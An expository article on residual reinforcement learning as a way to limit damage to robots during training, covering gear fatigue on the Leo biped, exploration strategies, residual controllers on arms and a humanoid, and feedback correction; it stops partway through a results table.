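# Residual reinforcement learning as protection against robots damaging themselves during training

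## How learning by trial and error damages robots

Residual reinforcement learning is a method of training robots in which an existing controller keeps running and a learned program adds a correction to its commands. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to make robots walk, play soccer and fly helicopters. It does very well in simulation, but on a physical robot the trials strain the gears, lead to falls and can break nearby objects. How much of this damage an existing controller can prevent depends on the type of damage and where in the learning process it arises.

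### States, actions, rewards and controllers

At each time step, the learning program receives a *state*, a list of measurements such as joint angles and speeds, and sends back an *action*, such as a voltage for each motor. The designer's formula then turns what happened into a single number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Training changes the policy to increase the *return*, the total reward over the long run. Later rewards usually count for less, and in that case the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1.

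Schuitema (2012) points out in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* that rewards indicate what the designer wants but not how to achieve it. The learner must discover how by *exploration*, trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In practice, the program adds random noise to the policy's output or occasionally replaces the output with a random action.

Many methods store their experience in a *value function*, Q(s, a). This is an estimate of the return that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then carries on with its current policy. An algorithm called SARSA corrects the estimate after every step:

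Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

The update shows why a learner without prior knowledge has to experience a bad outcome before it can avoid it. If a walking robot's estimates all start at zero, an action that will topple it has the same estimate as one that will save it. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, simulated a walking robot with a penalty of 125 points for a fall and α set to 0.2. With these settings, the first fall lowers the estimate for the final action from 0 to −25, a fifth of the way to −125. In the plain form of the algorithm, the previous action keeps its old estimate, even though it may have been the real mistake. Refinements carry the correction back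 to earlier actions and over to similar states, so the robot need not fall from every possible posture, but it still has to fall. More generally, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) state in *SafeExplorer* that without prior knowledge of how the robot moves, no one can guarantee safety at every step of training, and that the realistic target is as few falls as possible.

A robot can break itself in this phase because the program tries actions at random and, at the start, has no information that would lead it to avoid damaging ones. People sometimes call such a robot self-destructive, meaning that it damages itself, not that it has a motive to do so.

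Most robots in use move without learning. A *feedback controller* measures the gap between where a joint is and where it should be, and computes a command that shrinks the gap. A common form, the proportional-derivative controller, sets the torque to K_p × (target angle − measured angle) − K_d × (joint speed). The K_p term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the K_d term damps the motion. If somebody pushes the joint away from its target, the opposing torque grows with the gap, which engineers call disturbance rejection. An engineer chooses K_p and K_d beforehand, so the controller can work from the start, but it does not improve with practice.

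### Falls, wear and broken crockery

The most visible harm is sudden damage, when a fall or collision bends, cracks or snaps a part. Researchers usually measure it by counting falls. This measure is crude because a stumble onto padding counts the same as a crash at full speed, but the data are easy to collect and hard to dispute. An obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for falling in the reward, but the learner receives that penalty only after the fall. Van Diepen (2011), in *Avoiding failure states during reinforcement learning*, considered this remedy for a walking robot and warned that too severe a penalty causes problems of its own.

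Gradual wear is harder to see. A gearbox has a little play between its teeth, called backlash. When the motor's torque reverses, the motor turns freely across this gap and picks up speed, and the teeth then strike each other on their opposite faces. One strike does no visible harm, but metal can withstand only a limited number of load cycles, and that number falls steeply as the stress rises. In the curve that Meijdam fitted for aluminium gears, doubling the stress cuts the number of survivable cycles about fourteenfold. Random actions are close to the worst case because they reverse the torque often, sometimes from one extreme to the other.

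To turn this into a measurement, Meijdam computed the torque at each re-engagement of the gears, converted it to a stress at the base of the tooth, and looked up N, the number of such cycles the material would survive. The gear in question has 45 teeth, which Meijdam assumed to share the load equally. Each re-engagement therefore uses up 1/(45N) of the gear's life, and the accumulated fatigue is the sum

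F = Σ 1/(45Nₖ)

over all re-engagements k. The model predicts failure when F reaches 1. Falls and footsteps do not enter the sum at all.

Trial and error also damages the robot's surroundings, and until recently researchers had no general way to score this damage. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) introduced one for simulated household robots. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. At each step, the software splits the contact forces on a part into those along its acceleration, as in a knock or a drop, and those across it, as in squeezing or pressing. A weighted sum of the two gives the load. If the load exceeds the part's threshold, the software multiplies the excess by a fragility factor and subtracts the result from the part's health. An object's health is that of its least healthy part. In one of the two simulators used, similar rules cover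 heat and spilled liquid. The thresholds are rough settings for each material, so the scores can rank behaviours but not predict when a real wine bottle will crack. Unlike an ordinary task score, they distinguish a robot that puts a plate on the table intact from one that breaks it in the process.

### Five minutes of learning on Leo

Leo, a two-legged robot that Schuitema developed at Delft University of Technology specifically for reinforcement learning, is the best-documented case of a robot wearing itself out in training. A boom keeps it from falling sideways, and an arm lets it stand up after a fall. Foam pads protect its body, and elastic couplings between the motors and legs soften shocks to the gears.

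In Schuitema's experiments, as reported by Meijdam, the robot Leo walked for more than eight hours without a breakdown when it used a preprogrammed controller. Something failed about every half hour while Leo was optimising a gait by reinforcement learning, and about every five minutes on average when it learned from scratch. Usually a gearbox broke, most often in the hip. Meijdam adds that Leo needed roughly 5,000 falls to learn a stable gait. That many falls is impractical for a robot that needs a repair every five minutes.

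The cause of the five-minute figure is less settled than later citations suggest. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) calls it a direct result of large and rapidly changing motor torques and cites Meijdam, but Meijdam's own bench test gave evidence against this. Meijdam attached a motor of Leo's type to a pendulum with about the inertia of Leo's leg and applied a random voltage twenty times a second. The fatigue model predicted failure after 298 seconds. Three gearboxes lasted 11,940, 13,380 and 11,220 seconds, an average of 12,180 seconds (well over three hours), even though the bench was harsher than the robot, with a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling. Meijdam concluded that random motions contribute little to the five-minute figure and that falls and footsteps may account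 for more of it, but allowed that random motion could explain why the hip gearboxes fail first.

The same bench tests did confirm that fast reversals wear gears. When Meijdam let the voltage change by no more than a third of its maximum per step, two further gearboxes were still running when the tests stopped after more than 61,000 seconds, at least five times as long as the earlier gearboxes. So the fatigue model correctly predicts that fast reversals shorten a gear's life, but its predicted lifetimes are off by a factor of about forty. Simulations that use the model predict that Leo's gears will last four to six minutes at the start of learning. This is close to the real figure, but probably by coincidence, given the model's error on the bench.

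### Nine ways to explore, compared

A gentler kind of randomness might reduce the strain that random actions put on a robot. Koryakovskiy (2018), in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, tested this idea on a simulated Leo because repeating the comparison on the real robot would have kept damaging it. The SARSA learner controlled three joints with seven voltage levels each, from −10.7 to +10.7 volts. An episode lasted 25 seconds or until a fall, and the reward favoured fast, energy-efficient walking. Koryakovskiy recorded the accumulated gear fatigue F, the number of falls, and the undiscounted return of the gait, averaging the results for each exploration strategy over 50 independent runs.

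Four of the strategies were already in common use. *Greedy* always takes the action with the highest estimated value, but it still tries many actions early on because the estimates start out random. *ε-greedy* does the same but picks a random action 5% of the time. *PADA* (previous action-dependent action) can only keep the previous voltage or move one level up or down. *OU* adds Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a random signal that changes gradually, so it pushes a joint the same way for many steps in a row. With this study's settings, the drift takes about a thousand steps (33 seconds) to fade, longer than an episode. The other strategies widen PADA's range or combine these methods.

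| Strategy | How it picks an action | Gear fatigue F | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest estimated value | 68.7 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | Greedy, with 5% fully random actions | 79.1 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| PADA | Within one level of the previous voltage | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | Within two levels of the previous voltage | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU | Greedy plus drifting noise at every step | 58.3 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
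| ε-PADA | Greedy, with 5% random moves of at most one level | 55.5 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| ε-OU | Greedy, with drifting noise on 5% of steps | 63.2 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| OU-PADA | Within one level of the previous voltage, plus drifting noise | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |
| AC-OU | Greedy, with 5% noisy variations on the previous action | 49.7 | 2,348 | 1,951 |

A fatigue of 79 means about 79 worn-out gears over one training run, according to the model. PADA reduces this to fewer than two. This is the largest change in the table, and it lies far outside the confidence intervals. But PADA also fell about two and a half times as often as Greedy, and its gait had the lowest return of all. OU produced by far the best gait but fell eight times as often as Greedy. None of the nine strategies had both the lowest fatigue and the fewest falls.

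Koryakovskiy's explanation is that a robot starting to tip over may need to reverse its torque suddenly to catch itself, which a rule against sudden changes also prevents. The results for PADA-2, which has two levels of freedom instead of one, fit this explanation, since falls dropped from 5,099 to 2,962 while fatigue rose from 1.9 to 4.9. However, adding PADA's limit to OU noise worsened the gait but lowered both fatigue and falls, presumably because unrestrained OU noise was itself causing many of the falls. In Meijdam's earlier simulation, with 15 trials per method, the fall rates of PADA and ordinary SARSA did not differ significantly. There is good evidence that the restriction reduces wear, but how much it adds to the falls seems to depend on the set-up.

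The choice of exploration strategy depends on which part of the robot is weakest. For Leo, which has soft aluminium gears, Koryakovskiy recommends the strategies that restrict changes in voltage. A robot that has hardened steel gears but breaks when it falls would do better with Greedy, ε-PADA, ε-OU or AC-OU. Plain ε-greedy, a textbook default, is a poor choice on hardware, because ε-OU had about 40% fewer falls while its fatigue and return stayed within the same confidence intervals.

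Both measures are incomplete. The fatigue score ignores footsteps, and the OU gait swung its feet into the ground at 0.87 metres per second, compared with 0.66 for ε-greedy, so it would presumably wear out a real Leo faster than the table shows. The bench test is also a reason to treat the fatigue column as a ranking and not take the figure of 79 gears literally. In *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin (2025) developed a smoother form of exploration noise, used it to train directly on physical robots, and likewise found that smoothness reduces performance somewhat.

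### Does faster learning mean less damage?

Total damage to a robot is the rate of damage multiplied by the time spent learning. Halving the number of trials therefore halves the damage if the rate stays the same, but many researchers' assumption that shorter training is the way to protect a robot fails when the rate changes too. In these experiments, the rate varied far more between strategies than learning speed did. PADA learned only slightly more slowly than the other strategies, but it caused about one-fortieth as much fatigue as ε-greedy.

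Koryakovskiy also tested the belief directly, again with a simulated Leo. One learner practised walking from the start, while another practised balancing first and switched to walking at a time the experimenter chose. Learning to balance first made training longer but reduced the number of falls by about 29%, or by 48% when Leo had a 60% heavier torso. Falls decreased partly because balancing was easier to learn than walking, and partly because the balancing skill steered the robot away from risky actions once it began to walk. A simulated walker with a light upper body and differently built feet showed no significant reduction. Koryakovskiy drew a similar conclusion from the physical Leo, which was slow to learn to squat but put little strain on its hardware.

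Damage depends on which actions a robot tries while learning, and the speed of learning is at best a loose guide to that. Learning slowly does not in itself protect the robot. In Meijdam's tests on a real pendulum, PADA learned significantly faster than unrestricted SARSA, and the predicted gear life also doubled.

### Why simulation does not remove the problem

The other common answer is to train the robot in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Much of the recent progress in legged robots came about this way, but transferring the policy to hardware is the weak point. Raffin notes that developers rely on laborious modelling and heavy randomisation of the simulated physics, so that the policy copes with many slightly different robots, and that even this carries no guarantee. Balaji and colleagues add that most simulators do not register damage, so their safety is "largely artificial". A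 policy can get a perfect score in simulation using a method that would crush the object or burn out the arm in reality. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, further training on the physical robot has become common practice in legged locomotion, and falls during this training can cause damage. Simulation shortens the dangerous phase, often by a great deal, but the robot usually still has to do some of its learning on hardware.

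Leo's eight hours under a preprogrammed controller suggest another approach, in which a working controller stays active throughout training and the learner only adjusts its commands. The learner then starts from behaviour the hardware can survive, and the controller keeps correcting errors while the learner experiments.

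## How a learned correction is added to a working controller

Residual reinforcement learning rests on one addition. At each time step the existing controller, or *base controller*, computes a command from the current state, exactly as it would if no training were going on. The *residual policy*, usually a small neural network, computes a correction for the same state. The motors receive the sum:

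executed action = base command + residual

If the base controller commands a torque of 2.0 newton-metres at a joint and the residual policy outputs −0.3, the motor receives the sum, 1.7. Training changes the residual policy but not the base controller.

Two teams developed this scheme independently in late 2018. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a physical arm with it in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, and Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tried it on six simulated tasks in *Residual Policy Learning*. Both teams started from the observation that ordinary controllers move an arm along a path well but handle friction and contact poorly, because nobody can write accurate equations for how a gripper rubs against a block. Reinforcement learning needs no such equations, but it wastes most of its early trials learning to move the arm, which an ordinary controller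 can already do.

### One training step

Johannink and colleagues train with TD3, an actor-critic method. The *actor* is the residual policy itself, a network with adjustable weights θ. The *critic* is a second network that estimates the value function Q(s, a). The critic improves by comparing its estimates with recorded experience, and the training program then shifts the actor's weights towards outputs that the critic rates more highly. One pass through the loop looks like this, with invented numbers for a single joint:

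1. The program reads the state s, which for the arm includes the gripper's position, the forces on it and the positions of nearby objects.
2. The actor computes a residual of 0.1. The program adds random exploration noise, which this time happens to be −0.4, so the noisy residual u is −0.3.
3. The base controller computes its own command, 2.0. The program adds the two, and the executed action u′ = 1.7 goes to the robot.
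4. The robot moves, and the program reads the next state s′.
5. The program stores s, u and s′ in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past steps.
6. The program draws a random batch of old steps from the buffer and uses it to update the actor and the critic.

Step 5 stores the noisy residual, −0.3, in the buffer. The learner keeps no record of the full torque the motor produced, 1.7, even though the robot's motion depends on it.

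### The base controller as part of the environment

Silver and colleagues explain why it works. The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of the possible states and actions, the reward, the discount factor, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A fixed base controller π turns the original problem into a new one, the *residual MDP*, which differs only in its transition function:

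T^(π)(s, a, s′) = T(s, π(s) + a, s′)

Taking the action a in the new problem has the same effect as taking π(s) + a in the old one, so the base controller becomes part of the dynamics the learner trains on. When the learner outputs zero, the arm still moves toward the goal under the base controller. Any standard algorithm can train on the new problem without modification, and it needs no record of the base commands because the state determines them.

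That last step assumes that the base controller always gives the same command in the same state. If it does not, the same residual in the same state has different effects at different times, and the learner cannot observe why. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) deals with an extreme case, in which the base controller is a human operator. It adds the base command a₀ to the state, so the learner chooses a correction based on the pair (s, a₀). Other recent systems change the critic's input. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), the critic estimates the value of the summed action, regardless of how the sum divides between base and residual. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives the critic the sum and cites earlier comparisons in which this worked best.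 Storing only the residual, as in step 5, is therefore the most outdated part of the 2018 recipe.

The base controller also need not be *differentiable*, meaning that nobody has to be able to compute how its output would change with a small change in its input or settings. To improve the actor, the program asks how the critic's estimate changes with the weights θ. By the chain rule this is the change in Q per unit of action, multiplied by the change in action per unit of θ. The action is π(s) + f_θ(s), where f_θ is the residual policy, and the first term does not contain θ. So

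∇_θ [π(s) + f_θ(s)] = ∇_θ f_θ(s)

and the base controller drops out of the calculation. One of Silver and colleagues' base controllers is a list of four if-then rules for pushing a block. Another looks up the nearest of 500 stored states and repeats the command filed there. Neither has a useful derivative, and neither needs one. An engineer can put a residual on top of a factory controller without opening it up.

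### Starting from the base behaviour

A new neural network has random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary. Adding them to a good controller's outputs would push the robot off course from the start. Silver and colleagues prevent this by setting the weights of the network's last layer to zero. The network then outputs zero in every state, and the robot begins with the base controller's behaviour. The network can still learn because the updates to those weights depend on the signals from the layers below, which are not zero.

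The critic also starts with random weights, so its early estimates are meaningless, but training still uses them to update the actor. As a result, performance can get worse even with a perfect base controller. Silver and colleagues add a *burn-in* period in which they train only the critic and keep the actor fixed until the critic's error falls below a threshold.

This did not fully work. In the first task, the success rate dropped soon after training began, then recovered and overtook the alternatives. The same happened in later tasks. A stricter threshold reduced the drop but made little difference to the total training time, so they accepted the drop. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a physical robot would perform worse than its original controller during the drop, and any damage would need repair even if training ended well. *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications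 to Antenna Control* (2022) describes the same risk and attributes it to the same cause, a random critic that steers the actor in the wrong direction.

In more recent experiments, Ma and colleagues instead let the base policy run alone before training and put its experience, 20,000 steps by default, into the replay buffer. In simulated manipulation tasks, the critic's estimates then quickly approached the base policy's actual returns. Without this data, the estimates soon drifted away from those returns, and training failed completely on the hardest task, inserting a peg into a hole from the side. Also adding a separate phase that trained only the critic did not help and often slowed learning.

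This does not quite contradict Silver and colleagues, because the two teams used different algorithms. Ma and colleagues used SAC, which rewards the learner for acting unpredictably. A residual policy that starts near zero is almost perfectly predictable, so this bonus becomes a large negative term that outweighs the task reward while the critic trains. DDPG, which Silver and colleagues used, has no such term. A more useful finding for protecting hardware is that adding exploration to the warm-up data brought no benefit, so the robot can collect those 20,000 steps by running its existing controller.

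None of these measures removes exploration noise. When the residual is zero, the robot executes the base command plus noise. Silver and colleagues scaled all commands to lie between −1 and 1 and added Gaussian noise of size 0.2, or 0.1 in the tasks with a hook. They also replaced the learner's output with a random one 30% of the time. The robot therefore starts from its base controller's behaviour only on average, and at any moment the noise may disturb it strongly. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) varied the noise on the residual and found that too much made the robot's behaviour unstable and caused early failures, while too little kept the policy from improving. How well the robot tolerates the noise depends on how well the base controller rejects disturbances.

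### Block assembly on a physical arm

Johannink and colleagues set a Sawyer robot, an arm with seven joints, the task of lowering a block into the gap between two standing blocks without moving them or knocking them over. They divided the state into s_m, which describes the robot, and s_o, which describes the objects. Engineers usually know fairly well how an arm moves in response to its motors, and how a block moves on its own. They rarely know the coupling between the two, where friction and contact forces dominate.

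The reward divides in the same way, into f(s_m) + g(s_o). The first part pays for bringing the gripper to the gap, which a hand-designed controller can do before any learning. The second pays for keeping the blocks upright and in place, and this is the learner's job. On the physical arm the full reward was

r = −(distance of the gripper from its goal) − λ(tilt of the blocks) − μ(displacement of the blocks) − β(rotation of the blocks about the vertical)

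with weights λ, μ and β. It has no term for force on the arm or wear in its joints, so nothing in it rewarded the learner for sparing the robot.

The learner and the base controller are less separate than the formula suggests, because the learner can affect the blocks only by moving the arm, which interferes with what the base controller is doing. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed feedback controller makes the arm's position error shrink exponentially if the learned residual is left out of the calculation. They give no such guarantee with the residual included.

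In the real set-up, a camera system tracked the blocks, and commands went through an impedance controller, which makes an arm yield somewhat like a spring when it hits something. Johannink and colleagues had designed this controller to be smooth and to tolerate contact. When the two standing blocks were properly aligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, and so did the version with a learned residual. The experimenters then randomly left each block straight or rotated it 20 degrees one way or the other, so that a straight descent no longer fitted the gap. The hand-designed controller now succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the residual version in 15 of 20. People judged success by eye, but a difference this large is hard to explain by luck or generous scoring. The arm had learned to nudge the blocks gently into line before it pushed the new one in. Learning this took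 about 8,000 samples, or roughly three hours.

Johannink and colleagues also tested residual learning with faulty commands. In simulation, they imitated a badly calibrated actuator by adding random noise to every command and gradually moving the noise's average away from zero, to as much as 0.2. The hand-designed controller got steadily worse as this bias grew, but with a residual the return stayed about constant, because the learner could "simply counteract the bias". Residual learning also worked on the physical arm with biased commands. In another test, they trained policies in simulation, with the two side blocks fixed in place, before continuing on the real arm. With this head start, residual learning solved that easier task in fewer than 1,000 time steps.

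Safety was one of the researchers' reasons for developing the method, and they describe the exploratory behaviour of reinforcement learning as a safety concern in manufacturing. They observed that the arm moved more widely when it learned without a base controller, which they call potentially dangerous on hardware. The experiment is good evidence that a residual can learn a contact task on a real arm in an afternoon, but it shows only indirectly that the residual arrangement protected the arm from damage. The paper does not report hard collisions, peak forces or worn parts for either method, so the case for protection rests on the narrower range of movement. The yielding impedance controller may also have prevented damage, and it would have done so with or without a residual.

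### Six simulated tasks

Silver and colleagues wanted to know how bad a base controller can be and still help. They gave each task a controller with a particular flaw and compared the controller alone, the controller with a residual, and learning from scratch. The table gives approximate success rates for five of the tasks.

| Task | Flaw in the base controller | Base alone | With residual | From scratch |
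|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target | Plans only a short way ahead, using six directions of movement | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Tuned for more than five times as much friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up a block and place it | Overreacts, so the gripper oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | Designed for exact position readings | 15% | 80% | Close to zero |
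| Drag odd-shaped objects with a hook over hidden bumps | Designed for a cube on a bare table | 55% | Just under 80% | Close to zero |

The sixth task used a different arm and a base controller that had itself been learned. The residual version beat that controller and matched the performance of learning from scratch while using less data.

A base controller might help simply by leading the learner to rewards. To test this, Silver and colleagues included a learner that used the base controller only as a guide during training. It carried out the base controller's command on 48% of steps, a random action on 12%, and its own policy's choice on 40%. The final policy had to work without the base controller. This learner did almost as well as residual learning in the plain pushing task. With the hook and noisy sensors, it began to succeed only after five million steps, whereas residual learning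 quickly reached 80% success. So the base controller helps in easy tasks mostly by guiding exploration, but in hard tasks it also helps to keep adding the controller's command to the learned correction.

### Why addition alone blocks nothing

Adding a learned correction to a proven controller does not ensure that exploration stays close to that controller's behavior, although people often describe the method as safe by construction. For example, *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the method to the electronic control units of engines, calls the training process safer because exploration "always takes place in the vicinity" of the proven controller.

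Let π be the base controller and let π* be any other policy at all, including one that drives the arm into the table. Choose the residual

f(s) = π*(s) − π(s)

If the residual equals π*(s) − π(s), the difference between another policy and the base controller, the executed action is π(s) + π*(s) − π(s) = π*(s). The base controller is still running but no longer has any effect. If nothing limits the residual, the sum can express almost any policy that a network could express on its own. The match may be imperfect because a network may only approximate the difference, especially when the base controller switches abruptly between rules, and because its outputs usually have a finite range. That range offers little protection, because if base commands and residuals both lie between −1 and 1, the residual can lower a base command of 0.8 to as little as −0.2. It can stop any movement the base controller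 commands and reverse any below full strength.

The base controller still determines where training begins. With the last layer initialised to zero, the learner starts at the base behaviour and moves away from it in small updates, and policies close to a good controller are often decent too. This advantage lasts only as long as the reward favours staying close. Silver and colleagues treat the residual as a correction when the base controller is nearly right, but when it is far from right they treat the base commands only as "hints" for exploration.

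The same property helped in the biased-controller test, where the learner used the reward to remove an unwanted part of the command. But the learner can distinguish errors from precautions only by their effect on the reward. If the base controller brakes the arm as it approaches a table and the reward favors speed, a residual that cancels the braking gets more reward until the arm first hits the table hard.

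*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) comes close to testing this. In its experiment, a simulated mobile robot had to reach a goal in an arena with obstacles. The base controller, which was tuned to be cautious, steered the robot using attraction to the goal and repulsion from obstacles. Residual learning on top of this controller eventually improved on its performance by 95%, but the robot had multiple collisions during training. The paper's own method, which shifts control towards the base controller wherever the learned policy is uncertain, finished training in the same experiment without a collision. This was one simulated arena with a fixed start and goal, so the exact difference does not mean much, but the robot using residual learning did hit obstacles even though a base controller designed to avoid them was active throughout.

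Other results are more favourable to the method. In one of the obstacle set-ups in *RMP2* (2021), a neural residual on a hand-designed controller had few collisions during training, while an ordinary network crashed often, mainly in the first 200 of 500 training rounds. In another set-up, high rewards did not mean safe behaviour, but a residual with the same mathematical structure as the base controller earned about as much reward and kept collisions low.

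*Learning Vision-based Reactive Policies for Obstacle Avoidance* (2020) reports that, at the start of training, an arm with a base controller hit the obstacle more often than an arm learning from scratch. The base controller kept driving the arm towards the goal, past the obstacle, while the other arm moved at random and seldom came near it. In a milder example from Silver and colleagues, the base controller often pushed a slippery block off the table, while the policy learned from scratch had not touched the block after a million steps. Early in training, a competent controller can bring a robot into contact with more things that it might break. Comparing collisions with those of an untrained network can therefore make residual learning look better or worse than it is, depending on where the base controller moves the robot.

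Some researchers deliberately let the learner choose any action. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), the network receives the base command as an input and outputs the executed action directly. This is mathematically equivalent to an unlimited residual that can see the base command. The paper uses this design because a base policy trained on very few demonstrations may be far from the best action, and a residual confined to a fixed distance could then never reach it. A limit on the residual protects the robot only by ruling out some actions, which may include good ones.

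### A humanoid with a predictive base controller

*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a modern legged robot, the MIT Humanoid, which weighs about 25 kilograms and has ten motorised joints in its legs and eight in its arms. Its base controller uses *model predictive control* (MPC). A hundred times a second, the controller uses a physical model to plan the robot's motion and the forces under its feet over a short horizon, then carries out the beginning of the plan before replanning. This works well unless the model is wrong, for instance about the height of the ground.

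The residual policy is a network with three layers of 256 units, and it adjusts only the legs. It outputs target angles for the ten joints, which a proportional-derivative formula turns into torques. The motors then receive

τ = τ_MPC + λ τ_residual, with λ = 0.1

Jeon and colleagues set the network to zero at the start, but the residual is still not zero because the formula pulls each joint towards its default angle. The factor of 0.1 keeps this pull small, and the pull made a negligible difference in training. They could have avoided it by letting the network adjust the joint targets from the MPC plan, but decided against this because the planner sometimes fails and returns impossible targets, which the network would then be correcting. The formula scales down the network's output but does not cap it, so the network could cancel the factor by learning to output values ten times as large.

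All training took place in simulation, on up to 2,048 copies of the robot at once. A network trained with the same rewards but no base controller learned to vibrate the robot's ankles so fast that it glided across the floor, which the simulator's contact physics allowed but a real floor probably would not. The residual policy took proper steps and stayed close to the states that the base controller visits. Its joint speeds, torques and ground forces were typically lower, with smaller extremes. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy would transfer better to a physical robot. Training the residual policy for 1,000 rounds took three to four hours, compared with about half an hour for the network without a base controller.

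The residual also extended the range of forward speeds that the robot could follow by about 78%. When the base controller alone turned the robot at 2.5 radians per second, the robot's knees knocked together because the controller's planner has no rule against self-collision. The learner received a penalty for such collisions and learned to turn without them by raising the body and swinging the legs differently. The combined controller also crossed uneven ground that was not included in its training, where the base controller alone soon fell.

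Jeon and colleagues then compared the directions of the learned and base torques using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Around the moments when one foot lands and the other lifts off, the learned torques opposed the base torques almost completely. The residual was also largest relative to the base at about this time. The base controller lands the heel and toe together on a fixed schedule. The residual appears to relax this, with the ankle doing much more work and the foot landing in two stages. Even in a well-behaved system with a small blending factor, the residual opposes the base controller during part of every step, and the robot walks better as a result. The same opposition at the wrong moment could tip the robot over, and the summed torques alone don't show whether the opposition is helpful or harmful.

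The finished policy also ran on the physical humanoid, which walked forwards, walked sideways and turned. Jeon and colleagues kept these tests modest because they worried about breaking a custom-built machine, and did not try the fast turns in which the knees might collide.

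## How the base controller counteracts exploration

A base controller can protect a robot without blocking any of the learner's actions, because it measures the result of each action and corrects the resulting error. If exploration noise pushes a joint off course, a feedback controller reacts as it would to a bump from outside, because it measures the error and not the cause. The correction comes after the push, so the protection depends on how fast and how strongly the controller responds. The same response can cancel useful adjustments that the learner has found.

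### From random push to correction

Suppose a robot has a single joint with a target angle of 0 degrees, and at each time step the base controller commands a movement that removes 40% of the measured error. One cycle then runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The joint is at its target, so the base command is 0. The exploration noise happens to be +1, and the motor turns the joint to 1 degree.
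2. At the next step, the controller measures an error of 1 degree and commands −0.4. Without new noise, the joint moves back to 0.6 degrees.
3. The controller measures 0.6 degrees and commands −0.24, which leaves 0.36 degrees. After five corrections, less than a tenth of the original push remains.

During training, a new push arrives at every step, before the controller has finished correcting the last one. The error e then follows

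e_(k+1) = (1 − c) e_k + n_k

where c is the share of the error that the controller removes per step, here 0.4, and n_k is the random push. If the pushes are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the standard deviation of the error settles at 1/√(1 − (1 − c)²), or 1.25 degrees. Without the base controller, c is 0 and the pushes pile up. The typical error then reaches 10 degrees after 100 steps and 100 degrees after 10,000.

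The base controller can fail to prevent damage if it corrects too late or if the motors lack spare strength. If a controller acts thirty times a second, a joint turning at 5 radians per second moves almost 10 degrees between commands. If the arm hits a table edge within those 10 degrees, the next command comes too late to prevent the collision. A legged robot that leans past a certain angle will fall whatever its motors do, because gravity increases the lean faster than they can reduce it.

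A strong reaction can make the joint swing back and forth if measurements arrive late. With c = 0.9 and no delay, one correction leaves the joint only 0.1 degrees off. If every measurement arrives one step late, the controller keeps correcting an error that is already gone. The joint then swings to about 0.9 degrees on the other side, returns to about 0.8 degrees on the original side, and takes many more steps to settle. With the same delay and c greater than 1, the swings grow until something stops them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that negative feedback is not the same as stability.

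### Leo learns to squat

Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-plant mismatch compensation using reinforcement learning*, tested this kind of protection on Leo, the robot that broke about every five minutes when it learned to walk from scratch. Here Leo had to squat, moving a reference point on its body up and down between heights of 28 and 35 centimetres while a plate held its feet in place. Both legs received the same voltages. Tilting the torso by more than one radian (57.3 degrees) counted as a fall.

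The base controller used model predictive control. About thirty times a second, it planned one second ahead and looked for the voltages that would minimise the total of

L = 0.05 (height error)² + 0.10 (horizontal error of the centre of mass)² + 0.05 (posture error)² + 0.003 (joint speeds)²

The plan also had to keep the centre of mass between heel and toes, each joint within its range, and each voltage between −10 and +10 V. The controller's model left out friction in the gearboxes. In a simulation without friction, Leo completed three squats in 15 seconds. With friction, it stopped short of both target heights and completed none. The same happened on the real robot.

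The learner was meant to add the missing voltage. Its residual could also use the full 10 volts, so the limit could not stop it from overriding the base controller. Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding the learner.

*Compensatory Action Learning* (CAL) gives the learner almost the same aim as the base controller. With x for the robot's state and u for the executed voltages, the reward is

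r = −L(x_(k+1), u_k)

as long as the robot obeys the limits on balance and joint angles, and a large penalty otherwise. In these experiments, the researchers left out the penalty because they relied on the base controller to prevent falls.

*Model-Plant Mismatch Learning* (MPML) does not reward the task at all. ("Plant" is the engineers' word for the machine under control.) After each step, the program compares the robot's new state with x̂, the state that the base controller's model predicted from the base command alone:

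r = −‖x_(k+1) − x̂_(k+1)‖

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the real robot moves exactly as the frictionless model predicts, though in practice the program compared only the joint angles. The learner therefore trains the robot to behave like the model, and once the robot does, the base controller's plans work.

The table shows averages over ten simulated runs with friction. The cost is the total of L on the way to the upper height, and the deviation is measured against the base controller's movement in the frictionless simulation.

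| Method | Cost | Squats in 15 seconds | Deviation (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
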